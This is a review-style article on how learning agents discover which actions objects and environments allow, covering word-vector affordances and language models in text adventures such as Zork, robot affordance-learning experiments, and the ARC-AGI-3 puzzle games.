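People write about opening doors and drinking water far more often than about drinking doors. A program that has processed enough text can use such patterns to guess which commands make sense for an object it has never encountered in a game. Unlike the methods for removing impossible actions, this approach doesn't require someone to list the commands in advance. However, because the program relies on patterns in what people write, it may never propose an action that they seldom write about.

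### Verbs from word vectors

Fulda and colleagues used word2vec, a program that turns each word into a list of numbers, called a vector, based on the words that usually appear near it. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, and the differences between vectors can reflect relationships between words. In a well-known example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

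The researchers wanted a difference that leads from an object to something one can do with it. They wrote down 15 pairs of a verb and a noun, such as "sing song", "drink water", "ride horse" and "climb tree". For each pair, they subtracted the noun's vector from the verb's. The average of these differences is the affordance vector:

a = (1/15) × [ (sing − song) + (drink − water) + … + (paint − picture) ].

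To find verbs for a new noun, the program adds the vector *a* to the noun's vector and looks for the verbs closest to the result. Suppose each vector had only two numbers and *a* were (2, 1). If "sword" had the vector (4, 7), the program would look for verbs near (6, 8). Real word vectors usually have hundreds of numbers, but the procedure is the same.

With vectors trained on Wikipedia, the ten closest verbs to "sword" were "vanquish", "duel", "unsheathe", "wield", "summon", "behead", "battle", "impale", "overpower" and "cloak". Most of these make sense, although none of the 15 pairs mentioned a weapon. Counting which verbs appear within nine words of "sword" gave vaguer results, including "have", "make", "use" and "be".

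The method failed on "apple". The twelve closest words included "package", "install" and "reboot", because Wikipedia has more text about the company than about the fruit. "Eat" was not among them, even though "eat food" was one of the 15 pairs. Each word has only one vector, which has to cover all its meanings. The vector also doesn't change with the situation, so the program would suggest the same verbs for a door whether it was locked or open.

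The program also had to choose which objects to try, since a player can usually pick up a mug but not a sunset. Fulda and colleagues subtracted the vector for "tree" from the vector for "forest" and measured where each noun fell along the resulting direction. Nouns nearer the "tree" end were more likely to be things a player can handle. Using "building" and "brick" also worked reasonably well, but "big" and "small" did not work at all.

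### From 1,000 verbs to 30

The baseline agent could combine every noun in the game's text with the 1,000 most common verbs in Wikipedia. The affordance vector cut the verbs to 30 in each state, so five objects gave 150 combinations instead of 5,000. The researchers also gave both agents 11 words for moving around and six verbs that work on most objects in text adventures ("get", "drop", "push", "pull", "open" and "close"), so some of the knowledge didn't come from Wikipedia.

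Each agent played 50 games, with 1,000 rounds per game and 1,000 commands per round. The agents with shorter lists scored points in 16 games, and the baseline agent in 12. The agent that used both methods reached at best 31.45% of the maximum score, compared with 23.40% with only the verbs shortened, 4.33% with only the objects shortened, and 4.45% for the baseline. These are the highest scores at any point in training, so they measure how far the search got rather than how well the agents usually played.

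A shorter list is not always an improvement. Fulda and colleagues also tried picking 30 verbs at random for each round, choosing verbs by how often they appear near the noun, and looking verbs up in ConceptNet, a database of common-sense facts. These methods mostly did worse than the affordance vector because they removed verbs that the agent needed to score points. When 30 verbs are picked at random from 1,000, any given verb is available in only 3% of rounds.

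No agent scored in 32 of the games, and two other games crashed. Some of the 32 required commands with prepositions, such as "give dagger to wizard", which the agents could not form. Others required a name that the text did not give directly. For example, a game might describe "something shiny" at the bottom of a lake but accept only "get shiny object", and knowing that people pick up shiny things does not help an agent guess that wording.

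### A language model that proposes 30 commands

A language model can take the situation into account as well as the object. In *Keep CALM and Explore*, Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020) started with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Without further training, it did not produce commands that the games could interpret, so the researchers trained it on transcripts from ClubFloyd, a group that regularly plays text adventures together. The 426 transcripts covered 590 games and gave 223,527 examples of a command and the text that preceded it. The researchers left out transcripts of the games they planned to test the model on.

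The result was CALM, the Contextual Action Language Model. It reads the game's last two replies and the command between them, then lists the 30 commands a player would most likely type next. DRRN, the learning agent from the 2019 comparison, estimates the future reward of each listed command and chooses among them. A classifier uses the game's replies to identify commands that have failed and removes them. CALM doesn't change during play, so its proposals reflect what ClubFloyd's players tended to do, while DRRN learns what works in the particular game. People seem to separate proposing from choosing in a similar way in the experiments by Morris and colleagues, where past experience brought foods to mind and present circumstances guided the choice.

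Yao and colleagues trained the agents for a million steps on each of 28 games. They also tested a simpler version of CALM that pairs verbs with nouns from the game's text and ranks the pairs by how often their words follow each other in ClubFloyd commands.

| Agent | Where its commands came from | Average score (% of maximum) | Score in Zork (out of 350) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRRN | Jericho's list of valid actions | 13.0 | 32.6 |
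| KG-A2C | Its own commands, with Jericho's list as a guide during training | 10.8 | 34.0 |
| CALM with GPT-2 | Language model | 9.4 | 30.4 |
| NAIL | Handwritten rules and the game's text | 5.6 | 10.3 |
| CALM with word counts | Counts from ClubFloyd commands | 5.5 | 24.8 |

CALM with GPT-2 scored 69% more than NAIL, the best earlier agent that played without the true list. It closed about half the gap between NAIL and DRRN, which used the true list. In eight games it beat both agents that used the list. In *Inhumane*, it scored 25.7 out of 90, compared with 3.0 for KG-A2C and 0.7 for DRRN. Yao and colleagues suggest that the true list contains many commands that work but people never type, such as "throw egg at sword". CALM leaves these out, so the learner has fewer pointless commands to try.

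A high score also depended on learning which of the proposed commands to choose. An agent that chose among CALM's 30 commands at random averaged only 1.8%. General knowledge of language mattered too. The average was 6.8% with a GPT-2 trained only on the transcripts, and 8.1% with the usual pretrained GPT-2 and just a fifth of the transcripts. The researchers ran these variants only once, so small differences between them mean little.

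### When the right command is not on the list

CALM's 30 commands included about 40% of the valid actions at each step of the games' walkthroughs. Missing a useless action does no harm, but sometimes the missing action is essential. In the living room in Zork, for example, the next step in the walkthrough is "push rug". CALM's suggestions included "take rug", "get rug", "wear sword" and "knock on door", but no command that would move the rug. Eleven of the 30 were commands for leaving the room, of which only "east" worked.

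DRRN cannot choose a command that CALM has not proposed, however long it trains. If CALM omitted moving the rug every time the agent visited the room, the agent would never uncover the trapdoor and would miss the 25 points for going down into the cellar, along with everything beneath the house. CALM suggested "push rug", "pull rug" and "move rug" one step too late, after the walkthrough had moved the rug. In the dark cellar, its list included "turn off lamp", "sing" and "shout", but not "turn on lantern", which would have lit the room.

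CALM's list depends on the exact input text, including the last command. In another example from the same living room, it did propose "move rug". An agent may therefore get the missing command on a later visit, after doing something else. This probably explains how CALM averaged 30.4 points in Zork despite such gaps.

A longer list contains more valid actions but also more useless ones. The average score was 5.6% with 10 commands, 9.6% with 20, 9.4% with 30 and 9.2% with 40. The first ten were mostly common commands such as "east" and "get" followed by an object, while more complex ones came later. The best length varied from game to game.

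Another remedy would be to occasionally try commands outside the list, which works when the complete list is short. In Zork, if an agent spent 10% of its attempts on commands chosen evenly from all the candidates, each command would have about a 1 in 1.15 billion chance of being tried this way on any given attempt. Fulda and colleagues' six fixed verbs are more practical. Since "push" is one of them, their agent could have pushed the rug whenever it picked the rug as its object.

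Yao and colleagues asked whether CALM's list of commands limited the agents' scores. The agents' highest scores during training averaged 14.7%, well above their final average of 9.4%, so the learner often failed to repeat successes that the list allowed. This comparison does not show how much missing commands lowered the scores, because those successes used only commands on the list.

*Discrete Flow Matching for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes agents that play without the list of valid actions. Some fill Jericho's action templates with up to 24 words from the game's text, which gives at most 237 × 24² ≈ 137,000 commands in Zork. A rare verb such as "push" stays available because it comes from the game's code, but the method works only if the templates can be obtained.

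### Language models that play by themselves

Recent language models can propose commands and choose among them without any training on a particular game. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025; results updated December 2026) tests this on 122 text-based tasks, including 54 games written for human players. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a text-based game and instructs it to aim for the highest score and reply with a single short phrase. It also suggests typing "help" when stuck. The model gets no list of valid actions, no templates and no advice about the particular game.

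Most models play for 100 steps, but Cui and colleagues gave the newest ones, GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, 500 steps in each of the 54 games and ran each game five times. The models could see everything that had happened so far but could not save, restore or undo. The table shows their scores as percentages of the maximum, alongside the scores from following a walkthrough.

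| Player | All 54 games, 100 steps | All 54 games, 500 steps | Zork, 500 steps | *Sorcerer*, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.9 | 66.9 | 85.7 | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.0 | 57.0 | 100 | 11.0 |
| Walkthrough | 58.2 | 95.8 | 100 | 100 |

In 100 steps of play, GPT-6 Astra scored more than twice DRRN's 2019 average, which DRRN reached with long training and the true list of valid actions, although the two sets of games differ. Extra steps also helped GPT-6 Astra far more than they helped older models. In an earlier test on Zork, OpenAI's o3 scored 13.3% after 100 steps and only 20.9% after 1,000, because it spent most of the additional steps wandering.

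GPT-6 Astra stayed 29 to 33 points behind the walkthroughs throughout, and a lack of time was not the main reason. In 21 games, it did not reach the maximum score in any run, even though the walkthrough does so within 500 steps. These games account for 76% of its shortfall. They include *Sorcerer*, where a walkthrough earns every point within 300 steps.

### What a list or a hint is worth

Cui and colleagues also measured how much a small model, Qwen3-8B, gains from help in its prompt. They used ten computer-generated cooking games, in which the player collects ingredients and prepares them according to a recipe. The model scored 18% with the ordinary prompt and 39% when the prompt listed the valid actions at every step. It scored between 28% and 32% when the prompt gave the action templates instead, with or without some of the game's rules.

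The list more than doubled the score, and the templates alone provided most of this gain. The model could have obtained the templates by typing "help", which the ordinary prompt suggests. Even with the full list, the model missed more than 60% of the points, so finding valid commands was only part of the difficulty. The test covers one small model and ten simple games. A stronger model would probably gain less, since GPT-5.4 scored 100% on these games without the list.

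Listing the valid actions can also make results worse. When Cui and colleagues trained the same small model by reinforcement learning, including the valid actions in the prompt greatly improved its results on household tasks and a second group of simple games, made little difference on the cooking games, and worsened its results on a set of science tasks. The lists in the science tasks can become very long and include harmless-looking actions that make the task impossible to finish.

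Hints give a player more information than a list of possible actions does. In *TEXTQUESTS*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models on 25 games by Infocom, the publisher of Zork, with and without the official hint booklets. They measured progress by the essential puzzles and milestones that a model completed within 500 steps. GPT-5, the best model in the test, made 37.8% progress without hints and 70.0% with them. No model finished a game without hints, but GPT-5 finished five with them.

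According to the Zork booklet, the player can turn a bolt at the dam, but needs a wrench and must first activate the control panel. Such a hint supplies an action the model might not have proposed, along with the information that the action is worth taking and what has to come first. The improvement from 37.8% to 70.0% therefore reflects help with both finding actions and planning. The remaining 30% shows that the models could also fail to use the information in the booklet.

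Phan and colleagues let the models return to any earlier point in the game, which the TALES test does not allow. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 made over 10% more progress with this option than without it. Weaker models gained less, perhaps because they produced fewer ideas worth testing.

### Rejected and repeated commands

Strong language models rarely enter commands that a game rejects. Cui and colleagues examined ten leading models from before GPT-6 Astra, half of which reasoned at length before each command. The games returned an error for 6.9% of the reasoning models' commands and 9.7% of the other models' commands. Knowledge of English therefore removes nearly all of the invalid commands that random guessing produces, although some accepted commands, such as "look", change nothing in the game.

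The models were worse at remembering what had failed. Repeating cycles of commands appeared in 51.2% of the reasoning models' games and 52.4% of the other models' games. A model could notice an error, change its next command, and return to the failed one later. In an extreme case, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, typed "pray" 36 times in Zork. The game had replied that its prayers might be answered if it prayed enough, so a second or third attempt was reasonable, but by the tenth the model had good evidence that praying did nothing.

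Cui and colleagues wrote a program that counts such failures automatically. It looks for commands that a model keeps repeating word for word after the game has rejected them. Changing "ride horse" to "mount horse" does not count, because the new wording might work. A second check compares each command with the game's internal records to find references to objects that don't exist or are somewhere else. Over the first 100 steps, GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.1 failures of both kinds per game, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 8.2, and the weakest models had far more.

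After writing a command, some Claude models went on to invent the game's reply, write their next command and so on, sometimes until they reached an invented ending. Claude Opus 4.8 did this in 478 of 1,100 checked responses, and treated the invented events as real. Its average score on the affected games was 5.3%, compared with 38.9% when it had to submit each command through a separate tool. An agent needs the environment's real replies to learn which actions work, so how the harness separates commands from replies can matter as much as the model's knowledge.

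### Remembering a solution or finding one

Players have published many walkthroughs for Zork, and a model that learned one during training can type "push rug" without discovering anything. GPT-6 Astra's summary of its reasoning on its first step in Zork included the sentence "I know the classic walkthrough". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, mentioned a grue before the word had appeared in the game's text.

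The scores support the same conclusion. Claude Opus 5.5 earned every point in Zork within 500 steps in all five runs. That is only about 100 steps more than the walkthrough takes, which left little room for wrong turns and experiments. Phan and colleagues note that Infocom's games can take people more than 30 hours. A model that had to discover each command would almost certainly have needed more attempts.

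Memory alone doesn't explain the progress since 2025, though. Cui and colleagues found that earlier models also began remembered solutions but got stuck in loops when the character died or something unexpected happened, whereas GPT-6 Astra could return to the solution and continue. This ability is useful, but it is planning rather than discovering which actions are possible. *Playing With AI* (2026), which also tests language models on Zork, presents its method as a way to measure problem-solving rather than memorisation, but concedes that the models may have learned walkthroughs in training. The evidence from GPT-6 Astra makes it hard to defend the method as a measure of problem-solving in current models.

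CALM's results are easier to interpret because Yao and colleagues kept the test games out of the ClubFloyd data. When they added transcripts of eight test games, the average score rose from 9.4% to 10.9%. The largest gains were in games other than those eight, which suggests that the extra data mainly improved the small model's general knowledge of what to type. GPT-2's original training data might have included some walkthroughs, but these would have been little use to a model that could not yet write an acceptable command.

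A less well-known game gives better evidence of discovery. Cui and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on *Break-In*, where a cockerel guards a chicken coop. The model reasoned that a red hat might look like a rooster's comb. It put on the hat 40 steps later, and 14 steps after that, the cockerel inspected the player's head and let the player in. Wearing a hat is an ordinary action, but the model apparently had to work out from the scene that a hat could help it pass as a rooster. This single run of one game shows that the model can do this, but not how often.

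A newly written game is safer still, because a model cannot have learned an old walkthrough for it. *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* describes a ten-room dungeon game that derekjames wrote from scratch and introduced in April 2026 to test AI agents. The player has to find a handle, fit it to a crank in another room, and turn a rotating room until its openings line up with the doorways. Agents did badly at first, but a harness using Claude Opus 5 later became the first to solve the game, according to *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*. The harness, as well as the model, may have contributed to the success.

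A game is no longer unfamiliar to a model once the training data includes descriptions of it, and the author had already published accounts of these puzzles. Cui and colleagues therefore recommend games that do not exist until the test begins. For example, one model could write the game while another plays it and a person checks their exchanges.

### When is an unsuccessful command a waste?

Even with a new game, a researcher has to decide how to interpret the commands that earned nothing. Zork's living room, for example, has a wooden door that appears to be nailed shut. A player who doesn't know the game might sensibly try to open it, since the nails could be loose. A player who remembers the walkthrough would waste a step by trying the same command, but the record of the game would look identical in both cases.

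Cui and colleagues therefore have no automatic count of bad strategic choices. Judging whether a command was wasted would require knowing what the model already knew, which nobody can reliably infer from its training. They do report that commands a model had not used before led to new text without an error 76.5% of the time for the reasoning models and 65.8% for the others. This roughly measures productive exploration, but it doesn't count rejected commands that rule out a promising idea.

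The difference is easier to see when an agent records its reason in advance. In *Meta-TTL* (2026), an agent played *Balances*, a game about collecting spells, six times for up to 50 steps each. After each attempt, the system rewrote the agent's instructions based on what had happened. In the first attempt, the agent had copied a spell that makes an animal grow wings. Its new instructions were to cast the spell on a nearby horse and try "ride horse", then "mount horse" if that failed. The horse carried the agent across a chasm to a cave, which earned 5 more points. The agent's score rose from 10 to 25 over the six attempts.

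If neither command had worked, both would have been counted as wasted steps in a simple tally, although the test would still have settled whether the horse was a way across. The instructions also show that the agent got its idea of what might be possible from the description of the spell, and a second way to phrase it from knowledge of English.

Entropic Thoughts' *Evaluating LLMs Playing Text Adventures* considers not counting mistakes and examine commands as turns, since stronger models examine more things and a turn limit seems to penalise them for it. It ultimately counts every command, because examining things is probably part of how those models get further and typing valid commands is part of the skill. Unlike TDQN's score in the 2019 comparison, the result therefore depends on how many turns a model spends finding its actions as well as on how well it uses them.

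## Robots that learn what objects allow by trying

A text game replies to each command, and a rejected command usually uses up no more than one turn. A robot instead sends its motors continuous values, such as speeds and joint angles, so it has infinitely many possible actions until someone divides those values into steps. Even a coarse division leaves too many to test. *What Can I Do Here? Learning New Skills by Imagining Visual Affordances* (Khazatsky, Nair and colleagues, 2021) uses a robot arm that receives five commands per second, each made up of three speeds for the hand and one setting for the gripper. With only three possible values for each of these four numbers, there would be 3⁴ = 81 possible commands at each step and 81⁵ ≈ 3.5 billion ways to move for one second. At 30 seconds per trial, roughly the pace of that experiment, testing them all would take more than 3,000 years.

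One second of movement seldom achieves much. To open a drawer, the robot has to reach the handle, grip it and pull in the right direction, and no single one of these movements opens it. *Active Visual Perception* (2025) also warns that touching an object may damage it or change it in a way the robot cannot undo, and recommends touching things only when moving the camera could not safely provide the same information.

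### Exploring simulated kitchens

Nagarajan and Grauman (2020), in *Learning Affordance Landscapes for Interaction Exploration in 3D Environments*, avoided these difficulties by using a simulator and a list of ready-made verbs. Their agent could walk, turn, look up or down, and apply one of seven verbs to the object at the centre of its view: take, put, open, close, turn on, turn off and slice. The simulator carried out the action if it was possible, and the agent found out only whether it had succeeded. The agent trained in 20 kitchens, and the final tests took place in five others.

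The reward for applying verb a to object o was

reward = 1 if the attempt succeeds and c(a, o) = 0, otherwise 0,

where c(a, o) is the number of earlier successes with the same verb and object. Opening the fridge earned a point and closing it earned another, but opening it again earned nothing. The agent therefore did best by moving on to something new.

It also used its successes and failures to learn what usable things look like:

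1. At each attempt, it recorded the verb, the result and the position in the room of the point at the centre of its view.
2. At the end of the episode, it went back through all its camera images. For each verb, it labelled the pixels within 20 cm of a recorded point as a success or a failure, and left the rest unknown.
3. It trained a neural network to predict these labels from the image.

After the agent opened a cupboard, the area around the handle was labelled openable in every image that showed it, including earlier ones taken from across the room. From these labels, the network learned to recognise similar handles on cupboards the agent had never touched. Some labels were misleading, because trying to open a cupboard that was already open counted as a failure. The network also estimated how likely a place was to have a label, and gave low scores to places such as ceilings, where the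 agent seldom tried anything.

The network produced a map for each verb, showing where in the current view that verb would probably work. The agent's policy received these maps and the camera image, so it could head for promising places and choose a suitable verb. Its new attempts provided more labels, which improved the maps. The table shows averages over the seven verbs in the test kitchens.

| Agent | Attempts that succeeded (%) | Possible interactions found (%) |
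|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| Rewarded for reaching new places | 3.4 | 14.5 |
| Rewarded for approaching new objects | 4.2 | 16.8 |
| Rewarded for new interactions, with maps | 8.5 | 22.2 |

The agent with maps found as many interactions as the best competing agent in 42% fewer steps, and eventually found 1.33 times as many. An agent with the same reward but no maps found fewer than the agent with maps, so the maps contributed to the result. About 11 in 12 attempts still failed, which would be a serious problem in a real kitchen.

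The agent almost never sliced anything, because it first had to find and pick up a knife. It found 0.06% of possible slicing actions, compared with 0.44% for the random agent. Nagarajan and Grauman explain that trained agents overlook slicing in favour of easier interactions.

Exploration also prepared the agent for later tasks, with gains of up to 16 percentage points. After further training on each task, it put an object away in a drawer or cabinet in 27% of attempts, compared with 10.75% for the best competing method. It washed an object in only 3.75% of attempts, but no competing method exceeded 1.5%.

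The agent discovered which objects the seven verbs worked on, but it could not discover actions outside that set, such as wiping a table or pouring from a kettle.

*Planning with Affordances* (Mangannavar, 2025) used the same simulator to teach a robot where to stand to perform an action. The agent practised each action on each object in an otherwise empty room and recorded the positions from which it succeeded. A statistical model of these positions then supplied new ones to a planner, which worked out the order of the actions. In a room with 20 irrelevant objects, the agent moved an object out of its way and reached its goal in seven of ten runs, compared with four of ten when a person had written the rules for choosing positions. The agent had to be given the list of actions, their conditions and effects, and the exact position of every object. It also treated an action as impossible if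 every practice attempt had failed, so it could rule out a difficult action too early.

### Grouping movements by their effects

An agent without verbs can make random movements and group those that have similar results. Zarić, Hollenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Learning of Effective Actions in Robotics*, tried this with a simulated cube that jumps up stairs. Each command specified the direction and strength of a push. The robot made 2,000 random jumps, always from the same starting position, and recorded the effect of each:

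effect = state after the jump − state before the jump.

A clustering algorithm then sorted the effects into six groups, choosing that number because it separated them most clearly. In two of the groups the robot failed to reach the first step, and in the other four it rose by one, two, three or four steps. The program picked a few representative jumps from each group, and these became the robot's action set.

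A learning agent then used this set to climb a staircase of 15 steps. It earned more reward than agents whose jumps were evenly spaced or chosen at random. An agent that could make any jump did better still, but its neural network was about 85 times as large.

The researchers had to specify the range of motor commands and which measurements counted as effects. Including irrelevant measurements can make the groups harder to tell apart. The stairs made the groups easier to separate because they divide the results into distinct heights. On an open floor, the length of a jump varies continuously, so there is no clear boundary between kinds of action. The method also returns the robot to its starting position after every jump, much as Jericho restores a saved game.

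In *Joint Discovery of Object and Action Symbols through Effect Prediction*, Kilic, Kartal and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict how an object would move when a simulated robot arm acted on it, and what the robot's force and contact sensors would register. The network received each arm movement only as a code of five binary digits, so it could distinguish at most 32 actions. To predict well, it had to give different codes to movements with different effects. It learned from 5,000 random interactions with five objects, and a planner then combined the resulting actions into longer sequences.

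The robot could also classify a new object after three random trials. The network classified a ring as a ball by its appearance, but the ring didn't roll when pushed, so the robot treated it as a cube. The robot stacked objects more successfully when it classified them by behaviour than by appearance. With the ring, it succeeded in 56% of stacking attempts.

The 32 actions were only partly a discovery, because the researchers had scripted the two movements the robot used in its random interactions, a push and a pick-and-place. Each interaction moved the object 20 cm in a random direction. The network learned to tell the two movements and their directions apart, but the robot didn't discover how to grasp.

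### Affordances from correlations

Manoury, Nguyen and Buche (2019), in *Hierarchical Affordance Discovery using Intrinsic Motivation*, simulated a two-wheeled robot in a room with nine cylinders, some of which it could push. The robot could set the current to each wheel between −1 and 1, but it had no built-in actions such as "push".

After each series of actions, the robot checked which of its measurements had changed. If a known affordance explained the change, the robot added the new data to that affordance. Otherwise it tried taking more of the situation into account, and if that failed, it created a new affordance. It kept the new affordance only if that affordance predicted the results well enough.

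The robot chose what to practise through intrinsic motivation, a drive to explore without an outside reward. It preferred goals where its results had recently been improving. Suppose its average error in pushing a cylinder to one corner had fallen from 40 cm to 25 cm, while its error for another corner had stayed at 40 cm. It would continue with the first corner. It would practise a task less once it had mastered it, since there would be little left to improve. Some of its actions remained random, so it could still discover new effects.

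Within about 25 actions, the robot discovered that its wheels moved it. At first it ignored obstacles because it had not yet encountered any. By action 150 it had wrongly concluded that its movement depended on where it was relative to a particular object, but by action 175 it was using its distance sensor instead. It first bumped into a cylinder after about 500 actions and learned to push soon afterwards. It also learned that the effect of a push depended on the cylinder's radius and height.

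In most runs the robot found 12 affordances. The researchers had expected three: moving itself, pushing an object, and pushing one object with another. They describe the other nine as valid correlations, but a correlation isn't necessarily a useful action, so 12 is a generous count.

The robot could push one object with another after 2,100 actions. The only reinforcement learning method that mastered this task needed 32,000, even though it received a reward for reaching the goal. Part of the advantage came from planning, which let the robot combine what it had learned. The robot also had a list of all the objects and exact measurements of their position, shape, size and colour. A physical robot would have to get this information from its cameras, with some errors.

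### Imagining an outcome, then practising it

When people see an unfamiliar drawer, they can picture it open before they know how the handle works. Khazatsky and colleagues gave a robot a similar ability, which they call visuomotor affordance learning, or VAL. The robot began with about 1,000 recordings of successful movements, such as opening drawers and putting lids on pots. From these it learned three things:

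- a way to compress camera images into short codes, so that similar scenes have similar codes
- a model that takes the code of a scene and proposes codes for how it might look after a successful action
- a first policy for turning one scene into another.

In a new scene, the robot picks one of the proposed outcomes and tries to bring it about. It counts the attempt as a success if the code of the result is close enough to the code of the goal. It then uses the attempt to improve its policy and picks another outcome, so nobody has to supply a task or a reward. In one example the researchers describe, the goal was an open drawer, but the robot pulled so hard that the drawer came all the way out. The attempt still provided useful data.

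Khazatsky and colleagues tested VAL on a physical robot arm with objects that did not appear in the recordings. The robot practiced ten times in each scene, which took less than five minutes.

| Task | Success before practice (%) | Success after practice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a shoe | 12.5 | 50 |
| Close a drawer | 25 | 100 |
| Open a drawer | 62.5 | 100 |
| Put an object in a tray | 25 | 75 |
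| Put a lid on a pot | 37.5 | 87.5 |

An earlier method that also imagined goals never exceeded 17% success, partly because its imagined scenes were poorer. VAL's percentages are all multiples of 12.5, which suggests only about eight test attempts per task. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but the improvement on all five tasks is still convincing.

The recordings limit which outcomes the model can generate. When shown a new drawer that was not red, it generated images of a red drawer with a different handle, both open and closed. These were good enough for practice because the robot already had experience with drawers. A model trained only on recordings of drawers and pots would be unlikely to propose unscrewing a jar. VAL's proposals, like those of CALM, the language model trained on text-game transcripts, reflect what someone has done before.

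### Proposing an affordance when the known ones don't help

A model trained on far more text and images can suggest affordances missing from a robot's own records. In June 2026, Siva, Bhatt and colleagues presented such a system, A4D, in *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are*. It starts with a list of affordances such as "movable", "graspable" and "openable", and predicts from a picture which of them an object has.

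A4D uses CLIP, a model that turns both pictures and words into vectors. As in Fulda and colleagues' work on verbs, the difference between two vectors represents a relationship, in this case between an affordance and its opposite. The score of a picture is

score = (picture − opposite) · (affordance − opposite) / |affordance − opposite|²,

which is 0 at the opposite and 1 at the affordance. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, with "immovable" at (0, 0) and "movable" at (4, 2). A picture of a cart at (3, 3) would score (3 × 4 + 3 × 2) / (4² + 2²) = 0.9. Any score above 0.5 counts as movable. A4D also converts the score into a probability, and treats the judgement as uncertain if the probability is too far from both 0 and 1.

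If the scores for known affordances are inconclusive, A4D uses a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to generate others. In one demonstration, the instruction was to climb the stairs, and the scores for "supportable", "graspable" and "movable" were inconclusive. The vision-language model then generated "traversable", and the system selected the stairs.

The table compares A4D's accuracy with that of GPT-5.4, the strongest vision-language model in the test, though no longer among the strongest available.

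| Test | A4D (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Known affordances, familiar kinds of object | 94.2 | 78.9 |
| Known affordances, new kinds of object | 86.3 | 79.4 |
| New affordances, familiar kinds of object | 60.8 | 85.4 |
| New affordances, new kinds of object | 60.5 | 82.5 |

A4D takes 22 milliseconds per judgement, less than a hundredth of the time GPT-5.4 takes. It is also more accurate than GPT-5.4 on affordances it has learned, but much less accurate on new ones, so it needs help with those. In a separate test, 16 labelled pictures raised its accuracy on a new affordance from about 70% to over 90%. Those labels were correct, whereas GPT-5.4 mislabels about 15% of pictures, but accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers added errors at that rate.

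Learning new affordances can reduce accuracy on old ones. After three rounds of training on large sets of new pictures, accuracy on the original affordances fell from 98.5% to 57.9%. It fell less when training used only a few pictures at a time.

A4D names what an object allows, but the robot must already have a way of doing it. Calling the stairs traversable doesn't teach the robot to climb them. Siva and colleagues also acknowledge that A4D's judgements stay fixed after training, even if the robot tries an action and gets a different result.

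### Trials on physical robots

Gibson's theory would predict that people's knowledge of objects may not suit a robot's body. *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that, in experiments with several robots, the places people marked as suitable for an action did not reliably work for a gripper. Its method therefore starts from the human markings and adjusts them with a small amount of data from the robot. *ART* (2026) also adapts human knowledge to a robot, and reports 2,400 trials comparing five methods on a physical arm, with 12 objects and four kinds of action.

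A robot can detect some properties of an object only by acting on it. *Online Estimation and Manipulation of Articulated Objects* (2026) describes a robot that predicts from experience how an unfamiliar door or drawer will open, then corrects the prediction using what it senses while moving the object. Yuan and Holladay (2026), in *I Won't Know Until I Try*, gave a robot specific tests, such as pushing an object to see if it moves, pulling a drawer to see if it opens, or drawing a line to see if a pen has ink. The robot records both whether it has done a test and the result, so it doesn't confuse a locked drawer with one it hasn't tried.

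A test can also disrupt the rest of the plan, since pushing a can to see whether it moves may leave it somewhere else. Yuan and Holladay's robot looks again after each test, keeps the parts of its plan that still work and replaces the others. The robot treats a single test as conclusive, so one slip of the gripper could make it give up on a drawer that opens. Yuan and Holladay also chose the properties and tests in advance.

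*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAX, a system that lets a language-model agent control a robot through software, without demonstrations of the physical tasks or ready-made actions such as "open". In one task, a physical robot arm had to open an air fryer, put a banana in the basket and close it. Gripping the handle from the front, as a person would, left the arm too little room to pull. The agent found that it could grip a different part from above and pull the drawer out 3 cm at a time.

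The first success took 72 minutes of computation but only about 3 minutes of robot time. The computation may have spared the robot many physical attempts. The agent then saved its method as a program, which took 18 seconds of computation on its first run.

RAX still gives the agent commands to move the hand in a straight line, set the joint angles, or close the gripper with a chosen force. Other tools calculate the joint angles for a given hand position and preview a movement on a model of the robot. Before each movement, the software checks limits such as joint range and the edges of the workspace. It rejects unsafe commands and reports which limit they broke, so the agent can learn from these mistakes without moving the robot.

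In one simulated task, the agent also had to learn about its own body. It had no model of its robot hands, so it spent its first episode moving one joint at a time and watching the fingertips through a camera. It estimated the thumb's position to within 1.1 mm of the official model's value.

The safety checks did not prevent every accident, because they didn't cover everything in the room. A mobile robot turned on the spot and pushed a cabinet with the back of its base, so the agent began checking the area the base would sweep before every move. After the arm hit a camera with its elbow, the agent avoided unusual arm postures and recalibrated the camera. When the mobile robot overloaded its wrist by lifting a bucket while squatting, the operator told the agent to make the robot stand up first, and the agent saved this as a rule. The agent learned each rule only after something had gone wrong,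 which is acceptable when the harm is as minor as moving a cabinet a little, but not when a mistake could break something, such as a glass.

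## ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

Puzzle games are a safer place than robotics to study how an agent discovers what it can do, because a wrong move usually wastes only a turn, while a robot can break something. But the player must not have already learned the solution, as language models have with Zork. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation built by hand to test how people and AI systems learn something new. The foundation has made only 25 of the games public and keeps the rest secret, so that nobody can publish walkthroughs for a model to memorise. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and gets neither rules nor a stated goal.

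### Known inputs with unknown effects

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours, where nothing changes until the player acts. Each game accepts some or all of five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell, so there are at most 5 + 1 + 4,096 = 4,102 possible inputs. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, both people and AI systems learn in advance which inputs a game accepts, but not what those inputs do.

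An agent in these games starts with the list of actions that YamRL, Hou and colleagues' byte-generating program, lacked. It knows there is a third key but has to find out whether that key moves a character, rotates a bucket or currently does nothing. The games therefore test the discovery of effects more than the discovery of actions. Clicks are a partial exception, because most of the 4,096 cells may do nothing, and the agent has to find the few that work as buttons.

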